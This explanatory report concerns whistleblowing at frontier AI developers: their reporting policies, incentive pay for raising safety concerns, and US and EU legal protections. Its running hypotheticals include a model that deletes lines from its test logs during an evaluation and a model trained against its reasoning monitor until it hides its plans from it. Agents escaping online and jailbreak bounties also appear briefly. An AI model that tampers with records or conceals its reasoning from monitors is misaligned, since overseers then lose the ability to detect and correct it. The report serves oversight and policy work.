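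A link between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because employees' trust in their managers could explain both. Suppose employees at half of all companies trust their managers. These companies receive 20 reports per 1,000 employees, and 10 percent of them face a lawsuit. The other half receive 8 reports per 1,000 employees, and 20 percent face a lawsuit. Companies with more reports would then be half as likely to face a lawsuit, even if nobody acted on a report.

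The bias could also run the other way, because misconduct leads to both complaints and lawsuits. A badly behaved company may have many of each, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting. The study also covers all kinds of complaints, while the evaluator's report concerns a technical fault that might never lead to a lawsuit. The study is better evidence that executives should not be proud of a hotline that receives few reports than that a new hotline would make a developer safer.

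### What five developers promise

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024 and a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic published one in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their reporting policies.

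Google DeepMind and xAI answered a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The table uses their answers and, for OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' published policies.

| Company | What employees may report | Who receives it | Anonymity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Compliance; for misconduct, also managers, HR, Legal and others | Yes, with two-way messages | For misconduct, a reply in 2 working days and an update within 30 days; for anonymous safety concerns, a notice when the review ends |
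| Anthropic | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about him | Yes, through NAVEX | Messages through the hotline |
| Google DeepMind | Breaches of law or its safety framework, and other credible safety concerns | Board members, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Yes, with technical protection | A reply within 7 days and an outcome within 90 |
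| xAI | Breaches of law | Legal, HR or a regulator | Yes, but with no specified technical protection | No deadlines |

Less is public about Meta. Its code of conduct refers to a whistleblowing policy, and its staff can use an integrity line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when the news site Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees. AIWI campaigned for developers to publish their policies, and one developer, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

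The evaluator's options would differ greatly between these companies. At OpenAI, the altered logs would clearly count as a safety concern. At Anthropic, she might first have to decide whether they breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the anonymous channel as specifically for such breaches. Other safety suggestions go to a general forum, and urgent cases of harmful use go to an emergency system. What counts as a breach can also change, because the company revises the policy often and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

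A misleading test might not break any law, in which case the policy xAI described would not cover it. xAI gave its answers before a California law began requiring large developers to offer an anonymous channel in January 2026, so its rules may have improved.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot use its hotline's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance staff can send her questions through the hotline, so anonymity reduces D much less than it otherwise would. But each answer may reveal more about who she is, and the experts the staff consult may know her work. The deadlines would not help her either, because they apply to misconduct, and even a 30-day update would come three weeks after the release.

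### Whether company lawyers should receive complaints

OpenAI's 2024 policy invited employees to report misconduct to any member of its legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the same team would defend the company against any complaint. AIWI made a similar criticism and cited a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest rather than the whistleblower's.

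Despite this conflict, lawyers may welcome some reports, because a good lawyer would rather hear about a fault before a release than after an accident. The conflict is greater after harm has occurred, because a report may then be evidence against the company. Lawyers could also use their duty of confidentiality to keep discussions of the report out of court. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not rule this out, even in a retaliation case.

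OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the group sent its findings. Under the new version, compliance staff manage the hotline, track each report and check for conflicts of interest before assigning misconduct cases. AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. The legal team still has a role, since OpenAI lists it among the four teams that handle possible violations. AIWI also found it unclear how independent the compliance staff are of executives, and saw no way for an employee to appeal.

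At Anthropic, reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer rather than to lawyers. He also helps decide whether the company's risk assessments under that policy are good enough, which creates a different conflict of interest. If the evaluator thinks he approved a release on the basis of a false test, she has to judge whether her report is about him and should go to the president instead. An independent recipient, such as a board committee, would spare her that decision.

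### What the ratings measure

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on how well their policies cover AI safety. Two scored 9 out of 10, one scored 7, and the other five scored 0. The top three all got full marks for protecting employees who report breaches of a safety framework, but the company that scored 7 got no marks for protecting reports that it had misled evaluators, regulators or the public. In the institute's survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that their policies covered such misleading statements, while OpenAI did not select that option.

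These scores depend partly on what companies report about themselves. Google DeepMind described some of the most generous terms in the survey, but outsiders cannot check them against its internal policies. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. The two assessments cover different parts of the company and use different criteria, so both could be right.

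*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent on having an executive responsible for risk, who would be a natural recipient for the evaluator's report, but the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The study rated written commitments, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly.

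Outsiders would need to know what happens to the people who use a channel to judge whether it works. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how many of the people who reported have since left the company. As of early 2026, none of the five developers regularly published these figures, though Anthropic had committed to monitoring its system and had informally shared some information about its use. By contrast, 54 percent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on their cases.

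A developer may receive so few safety reports that publishing the details would identify the people who made them. If a company announced that it had received three reports in a year, one of them about altered test logs, the team lead of the evaluator who reported the logs would know who had done it. An outside body could avoid this by combining figures from several developers. It could publish, for example, that employees of five companies made 40 reports, and that 6 of the people who made them left within a year, compared with 4 out of 40 colleagues in similar jobs.

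## Can bonuses and equity reward people for reporting problems?

An employee who trusts her company's anonymous reporting channel may still have little reason to look for problems worth reporting. Her bonus, promotions and shares usually reward other things, such as finished tests and models released on time. A company could pay her for safety reports, which would raise R, the reward in the evaluator's inequality. It could also reduce the rewards that compete with reporting.

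### Paying for what a company can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when it can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores, which gives them a reason to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test.

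In the model, an employee divides her attention between tasks. With two tasks, her pay is

pay = fixed wage + a₁ × x₁ + a₂ × x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, which depend on her effort and on luck, and a₁ and a₂ are the bonus rates. More time on one task makes time on the other more costly to her, so she moves her attention to whichever pays better. If the company cannot measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws all her attention there. For a fixed wage, however, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that she will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as her employer asks. If the second task is essential, the best bonus for the first is therefore zero, even when the company can measure it well.

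Suppose the evaluator works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She spends 20 hours running planned safety tests and 20 looking for faults nobody planned for. If the value of her work is the product of those two numbers, it is 400. The company then offers a bonus for each planned test, and she spends 50 hours a week on those tests and none looking for other faults. The executives see more finished tests, but the value of her work has fallen to zero. She also has no reason to reopen the raw records of a model that has passed.

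Real employees are less extreme, because many care about safety or enjoy finding faults. One task can also help with another, and an evaluator who runs more tests may well come across more strange logs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that bonuses should be stronger when one task helps with another. A bonus for meeting a release date is harder to defend, since each hour the evaluator spends on a strange log makes a delay more likely.

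A company that cannot measure its employees' search for faults can still encourage it by tying less of their pay to competing work. Benchmark scores (results on standard tests of a model's abilities) and release dates should therefore have little effect on the pay of anyone it expects to notice faults. Changing bonuses alone may not be enough, because employees will still put the release date first if the company mostly promotes people whose models come out on time.

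Another solution is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person, who gets strong bonuses, and the tasks that are hardest to measure to another, who gets weak ones. A developer could pay some engineers bonuses for making training faster and pay its evaluators a fixed salary. But it cannot separate speed from care within a single task. The engineer who builds a safeguard is often the first to see its weaknesses, and a large bonus for finishing it gives the engineer a reason to overlook them.

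Some pay arrangements outside AI fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees pay at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned branches typically get no bonus tied to sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. This is only indirect support, because franchises and company-owned branches also differ in who bears the financial risk.

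### Why a warning has to pay

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a manager who chooses how hard to work, which the company cannot see, and then privately learns early on how likely his project is to succeed. He reports this likelihood, truthfully or not, and the company decides whether to cancel the project. The best contract pays him most for a success, less for a warning that leads the company to cancel, and least for a failure without a warning.

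Suppose a manager gets a $100,000 bonus if his project seems sound and nothing if a flaw comes to light. Suppose also that a subtle flaw has a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed. If he knows of such a flaw, staying silent earns him $20,000 on average, so a reward for reporting it must be at least that much to offset what he gives up.

Other projects are hopeless, and their flaws are certain to come out. Their managers would get nothing for staying silent, but they can also collect the $20,000 by giving a warning, because the company cannot tell the two kinds of warning apart. This cuts the difference in pay between a sound project and a hopeless one from $100,000 to $80,000, which gives managers less reason to do good work.

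The company can restore the difference by paying more for both outcomes. If q is the chance that a flaw passes unnoticed,

bonus for success = $100,000 / (1 − q)

payment for a warning = q × bonus for success

With q at 0.2, success pays $125,000 and a warning pays $25,000. If 80 out of 100 projects are sound, 10 have subtle flaws and 10 are hopeless, the average total cost of bonuses rises from $8.2 million to $10.5 million. The company gets 20 warnings for the extra $2.3 million, or $115,000 each. That would be well worth the money if a typical warning prevented $1 million of damage.

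Honest reporting costs money in this example, but punishing every flaw discourages it. If managers earn no more for a warning than for a failure, those who know of a subtle flaw will stay silent and hope it causes no harm. Levitt and Snyder cite police departments, where punishments are severe when problems come to light, so officers learn to protect themselves. They contrast this with *kaizen*, a Japanese approach in which companies expect workers to find problems and reward those who solve them.

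The price of honesty rises steeply when a flaw is likely to stay hidden.

| Chance that a flaw passes unnoticed | Bonus for success | Payment for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $105,000 | $5,000 |
| 20% | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

A frontier developer's situation may be close to the last row, because it needs to hear about small chances of serious harm. If a model has a 10 percent chance of failing visibly after release, its manager has a 90 percent chance of collecting the bonus by saying nothing. A payment for warnings large enough to match that would be extremely expensive. A flat salary is much cheaper because the manager loses no bonus by speaking up, but it also gives him less reason to work hard. Levitt and Snyder suggest that the value of early bad news partly explains why companies often use weak incentives.

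In Levitt and Snyder's model, the company pays nothing extra for warnings if it lets the project continue. It could prepare a backup, for instance, and still judge the manager by the final result. If it cancels the project, it never learns how the project would have turned out, so it knows less about how well the manager worked. Levitt and Snyder conclude that a company should commit to continuing some projects it expects to lose money on. This is poor advice for a dangerous AI model, because their calculation includes only the company's own losses, and much of the harm could fall on other people.

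If the evaluator did not build the model, its failure does not count against her work as it does against the manager's, so the company can reward her honesty without paying her for somebody else's failure. Levitt and Snyder make the same point about independent auditors. They add that an auditor who later discovers his own mistake has a reason to hide it, as the evaluator would if she had written the faulty script.

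### Ways to design a safety bonus

A fixed payment for each report would encourage trivial ones. At $1,000 a report, an evaluator who finds the same fault in ten log files could earn $10,000 by reporting each file separately, and her colleagues would have to read all ten reports. Paying more for serious faults would help, as long as the person who rates them is not responsible for the release date.

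A bonus for having few incidents is worse, because people can earn it by hiding them. Some employers have rewarded staff for keeping the number of reported workplace injuries low. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed such schemes in 2012. Experts and industry officials told the office that the schemes may discourage workers from reporting injuries. It found little research on how they affect reporting, so the case against them is based more on the incentive they create than on measured effects.

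Team bonuses can make this problem worse. If ten people each receive $50,000 for a quarter without an incident, anyone who reports one costs her nine colleagues a total of $450,000. But a team bonus could encourage reporting if independent reviewers checked a sample of the team's work and the bonus depended on what share of the faults they found the team had already reported. Extra trivial reports would do little to raise that share, and concealing faults would lower it. If the sample contained only a few faults, though, the bonus would depend heavily on luck.

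Deferred pay makes staying silent about a flaw less attractive because the flaw has more time to come out. Suppose the manager in Levitt and Snyder's model has to wait three years for his bonus and loses it if someone finds a flaw in the meantime. If the wait cuts the chance of a flaw staying hidden from 20 to 5 percent, the expected value of staying silent to keep a $100,000 bonus falls from $20,000 to $5,000, so the company can offer a smaller reward for a warning.

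If a company takes back bonuses for any flaw, an employee who discovers her own honest mistake a year later has a strong reason to hide it. The company should therefore reclaim money only from people who concealed a problem. Deferred pay also gives the company power over its critics, as OpenAI's former exit agreements did, so someone outside the company should decide whether an employee concealed a problem.

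Shares are already a form of deferred pay, and they can reward reporting as well as silence. In the earlier example, a report that delayed a release would reduce the value of the evaluator's $10 million of unvested shares by $100,000. If staying silent means a 5 percent chance of an accident that cuts the share price by 30 percent, silence costs her $150,000 on average. She is then financially better off reporting, but only if she would still hold the shares when the accident happened. The share price also doesn't reflect harm to the public that the company does not have to pay for.

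A company could also promise that an employee's shares will keep vesting if it dismisses her after she reports a safety problem in good faith. In the earlier example, the evaluator stood to lose $8 million in shares, after allowing for what a rival would offer her. With a one-in-twenty chance of dismissal, her expected loss was $400,000, and the effort of reporting was equivalent to losing another $5,000. Her report would raise the chance of a fix by 10 percentage points, so she would report only if she valued the fix at more than ten times the combined $405,000, or $4.05 million. If the company covered the whole loss of shares, only the effort would remain, and she would report if she valued the fix at more than $50,000. The company would also no longer save money by dismissing her before her shares vested.

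Someone who expected to be fired for poor work could abuse this promise by filing a report first. The company would probably exclude people it dismissed for misconduct, but then the protection would depend on who decides what counts as misconduct. OpenAI and the three safety employees it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about that. An outside arbitrator could settle such cases, although an employee might wait a long time for the money.

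Some existing policies seem to leave this gap. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, two developers said their policies set out specific punishments for people who retaliate, but neither selected the option for specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for the person who suffers the retaliation.

### What government rewards have achieved

The best evidence on paying for reports comes from the False Claims Act, the US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. A whistleblower files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, and the court keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates. The whistleblower gets 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the department joins a successful case, and 25 to 30 percent if she wins without it.

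*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied 5,138 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, many more than the handful of healthcare cases in the study by Dyck and colleagues. During that time, three appeals-court rulings increased the possible rewards in some parts of the country. The researchers compared the courts bound by each ruling with the others, which let them separate the effect of the rewards from national trends.

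Larger rewards led to 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated cases for 36.5 percent longer, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was more valuable. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent.

The additional lawsuits do not seem to have been weaker than the rest, although critics of rewards argue that money attracts weak claims. Fewer than 30 percent of all the lawsuits ended in a settlement, but if 100 lawsuits with 30 settlements became 107 with 33, about three of the seven new ones would have settled, a higher rate than before.

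This comparison is not conclusive, because one of the rulings also stopped the Justice Department from blocking settlements in cases it had not joined. Some weak cases may have settled for that reason. Companies also sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so a settlement does not prove fraud.

Another objection is that rewards lead employees to bypass their own company. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), found that whistleblowers had reported internally first in only half of the cases. They were less likely to do so at poorly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. In the 2021 study, larger rewards did not reduce the share who had reported internally first. But the researchers could not see problems that companies fixed after an internal report,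 because those never led to a lawsuit.

Dey and colleagues also found that in more than a third of the cases, whistleblowers said their company had fired them, and that only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. In the long term, the whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500, or 8.6 percent, lower than that of people of a similar age and the same gender who had held similar jobs at the same company. Whistleblowers could expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 21 years.

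The true loss may be larger. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but did not move house would appear to have lost nothing. Rewards also vary widely around the average, since most lawsuits do not end in a settlement. And $140,000 would mean much less to an AI researcher. For someone paid $1.5 million a year, an 8.6 percent loss is $129,000 a year, so the reward would cover about 13 months of lost income.

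Rewards may also deter misconduct before anyone reports it. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated companies' fraud risk using a score based on their accounts. After the SEC's reward programme began, the score fell by up to 22 percent at companies that state whistleblower laws had not already covered, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. Chicago Booth also reports Lee's separate estimate that state reward laws made accounting fraud 7 percent less likely. Lee argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* that protection from retaliation alone may not persuade employees to risk their careers.

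Very large rewards can make reporting less likely. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by the accounting scholar Zheng, who found that such rewards can lead companies to share less information with employees. Suppose 50 people can see a model's test logs, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting a serious fault to a regulator. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64 percent. If a larger reward raises each person's chance to 5 percent but the company responds by letting only 10 people see the logs, the chance of a report falls to 40 percent. Fewer people at the company could also notice the fault and fix it.

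These programmes would be hard to copy for AI safety because they pay a share of the money the government collects. If the evaluator's report stops a dangerous release, there may be no fine or stolen money to recover, so the evaluator might receive nothing. A government could instead pay fixed sums for valuable warnings, but officials would have to judge how much harm each had prevented.

### What AI developers disclose about pay and safety

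Little public information seems to be available on whether frontier developers consider safety reports when they set bonuses or decide promotions. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers detailed questions about whistleblowing, but none of them concerned bonuses or rewards for people who report. It would be useful to know whether anyone whose report delayed a release has since been promoted.

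After hackers broke into its email systems, Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress in a related area, cybersecurity. It also made security part of every employee's performance review. But security is easier to measure than many AI risks, and an executive could still do well on such a target by counting the flaws their staff fixed rather than looking for new ones.

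Elsewhere, companies that include AI in executives' bonuses may be rewarding its adoption rather than its safety. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Incentive Plans* covers about 2,500 shareholder reports that public companies filed in 2026. Only 58 of the companies included AI in their executive incentive plans, and 12 percent of those used an explicit AI measure.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) registers its shares for sale to the public, so more information about executive pay at AI developers may follow. Listed American companies have to describe how they pay their top executives each year, but not how they pay evaluators. A listing would also make it easier for employees to sell their shares before a hidden flaw became public.

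*Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who judge a model's risks should not own shares in the company that built it, so that they have no financial interest in its release. Safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear to receive shares. Paying 50 evaluators $1.5 million each in cash would cost $75 million a year, which a company that spends billions on computing could probably afford, although one reply to the post suggests that the companies may not have enough cash. Recruiting might be harder, because many candidates would not want to miss a rise in the share price. Evaluators paid in cash could also still lose their jobs.

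Developers are more open about paying outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would bypass the safeguards of one of its AI agents on ten biology and chemistry questions. Meta's bounties also cover catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such schemes work best when the company can define success in advance and check it quickly. They would not cover the evaluator's altered logs, because no outsider could have seen them. An engineer who gets nothing for reporting a weakness internally might also be tempted to tell a friend outside the company and share the $25,000.

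## How far does the law protect an employee who reports?

Whether the law protects an employee who loses her job for reporting a dangerous model depends on what she reported and whom she told. Much American whistleblower law protects only people who report a breach of the law. Many of the dangers that worry AI employees involve no such breach, because legislators have made few rules about how companies train and test models.

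Suppose the evaluator learns that her company has started training a model against its own monitor, software that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The model earns a higher score whenever the monitor finds nothing. It may learn to behave better, or it may learn to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, in which case the company has disabled one of its safeguards. Suppose also that no statute forbids this kind of training.

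No single federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law, but protections for private-sector workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. State law therefore matters a great deal, especially in California, where most of the relevant employees live, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or a manager. If the evaluator had only that law to rely on and the company fired her for reporting the training practice, it could argue that she had not reported a violation of any law.

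### What California added

California narrowed this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers that took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower section, reproduced on FindLaw, bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

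A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who makes training faster may not, even if he was the first to notice the new scoring rule. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, the phrase is so unclear that it could include a substantial share of a developer's staff or only part of its safety team.

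A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

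Training a model against its monitor could plausibly lead to a loss of control, but the evaluator would need reasonable grounds for expecting harm on that scale. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a danger is large enough, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short. An OpenAI employee who saw agents getting online in May 2026 would have had the same difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face that followed killed nobody, but her legal protection would depend on how much harm she could reasonably have foreseen, not on how much occurred.

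An employee may do better to check whether the company has broken its own safety commitments. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Before the law took effect in 2026, a developer might have violated its own safety policy without breaking any law. Now, if a company's framework says that it never trains models against their monitors, doing so violates SB 53, and any employee can report it under California's general whistleblower law.

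This gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. Bullock describes xAI's framework as cursory and general, but sufficient under SB 53. Employees of a company with a vague framework have fewer violations to report, even if its practices are more dangerous.

The altered logs from the earlier example are a harder case. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The company could argue that the model deleted the log lines during such an evaluation. The evaluator could answer that the test's designers meant to provoke escape attempts and never expected the model to tamper with the records.

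Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee monthly on their investigation, and share reports and responses at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. This should help warnings reach the board, but a warning shared only quarterly could arrive long after a model's release.

An employee may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her belief is honest but poorly founded, and her manager works out who she is and retaliates, she may have used the channel correctly and still have no claim under this section.

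### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Since January 2022, that section has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. It also covers former employees and many contractors. An employee normally has to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger.

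Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, mainly covers transparency, incident reports and independent audits. Employees there can rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers. Illinois now has wording similar to New York's, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states.

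The new AI laws still help employees indirectly, because employees can report a developer that violates them. But an employee's protection depends on where she works. If the evaluator's team had members in San Francisco and New York, those in New York could report the training practice to their state without showing that it might injure more than 50 people.

### Europe's rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and relatives or colleagues who might suffer because of a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

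The Directive does not protect every report of a lawful danger, but the AI Act makes more dangers reportable by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the evaluator's company had never considered what training against the monitor might do, she could reasonably suspect that it had breached this duty, even if no rule named the practice.

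The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. It lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive questions and updates through an encrypted inbox. For the first eight months, however, the Directive did not protect someone who used the tool to report only a breach of the AI Act.

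An evaluator in San Francisco could send her evidence to the AI Office, but the Directive would probably give her little protection because it takes effect through the employment laws of member states. A colleague in the company's Paris or Dublin office would be much better protected.

### What Congress has proposed

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI violation" to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. An AI violation includes any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also protect reports of security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

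The training practice fits this definition better than it fits SB 53's, because the evaluator would not have to estimate the number of casualties. But if she went to a regulator on the day she discovered the practice, the company could still argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

Under the bill, employees could not sign these rights away, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration before she sought relief. Senator Grassley's office, in *ICYMI*, cited AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

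The Senate bill has made little progress on its own. As of May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no action on it after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By October, the House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congress had still not finished the bill on 17 November, when the former congressman Todd Tiahrt urged it to do so in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), so the whistleblower protections were still a proposal. If they do not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce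 them in the next one.

Rival proposals would give employees less protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would protect only people who report violations of federal law. Bullock argues this adds little, because California and other states already protect such reports. He also notes that Trahan's office signalled it might strengthen the draft's protections.

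In July they proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists rules on transparency, audits, incident reports and emergency orders, but no whistleblower protections. Obernolte does not oppose such protections in principle, since he introduced the House version of Grassley's bill, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

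Both proposals would also override state laws. The June draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office argues that whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

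The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) overrides state duties on three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of their work, and the incidents they report to governments. The protection in California's SB 53 for employees who report catastrophic risk would probably survive, because a ban on punishing employees does not clearly fall under any of these, but the state's rules on safety frameworks probably would not. An employee who found that her company had broken its framework could then still report it under California's general law, but only as a breach of the federal duty to follow a framework.

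### Telling an outside safety group

The laws protect people who report to particular recipients, so they may not protect the evaluator if she describes the training practice to a non-profit that studies AI safety and the company dismisses her for it. She might have good reason to choose the non-profit, because its researchers would understand the problem and an official who answers a state hotline might not.

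| Law | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Whom she may tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No | Government, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | Only a catastrophic risk, and only for covered employees | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
| New York's section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Supervisors and public bodies |
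| EU Directive | No, but the AI Act's duties are broad | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

None of these laws lists a private safety group as a recipient of protected reports. Under SB 53, the evaluator could have taken the same information to California's Attorney General with some protection if she had reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe. Under the federal bill, she could have told congressional committee staff. The EU Directive protects some public disclosures, for example when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent, but a private email to a non-profit is not a public disclosure.

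Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes SB 53 as barring confidentiality agreements that prevent employees from speaking publicly. The statute bars only agreements that prevent reports to the recipients it names or reports under the general whistleblower law. An employee who relied on the broader description and spoke to a journalist could lose her job and have no claim under either law.

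If the company had told investors that its monitor was reliable, she could also report the problem to the SEC as a possible securities violation. A federal rule forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, though Debevoise notes that the SEC has recently put less emphasis on enforcing the rule.

Outside evaluators have a similar problem. An employee of a testing company who reports a dangerous flaw could lose her contract with the developer, and SB 53 does not protect her. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes extending the federal bill to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement. It would also protect people who help someone else make a lawful report. An employee could then explain the logs to a colleague who was preparing a complaint, but reports to a non-profit would still not be protected.

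The evaluator would be safest asking a lawyer whom she can report to with legal protection before she tells anyone. The non-profit could still help her explain the general technique in terms an official would understand, as long as she did not reveal confidential details about the model.

### Proving why the company dismissed her

An employer rarely admits to retaliation, so the result of a case often depends on who has to prove what. Under SB 53, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The federal bill would borrow similar rules from an aviation law. The EU Directive goes further, because once an employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes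 that the report caused the harm.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed the evaluator even if she had not reported. If the company only had to show that this was more likely than not, it would win. Clear and convincing evidence requires considerably more certainty, though courts do not attach an exact percentage to it, so the evaluator would probably win under that standard.

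A breach of information rules can change that. If she reported the practice to her manager and later emailed the non-profit, the law protects only the report to her manager. The company can say that it dismissed her for the email. It may have the email as evidence, while she has to reconstruct her managers' motives from records they control. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so the company might also challenge how she obtained her evidence.

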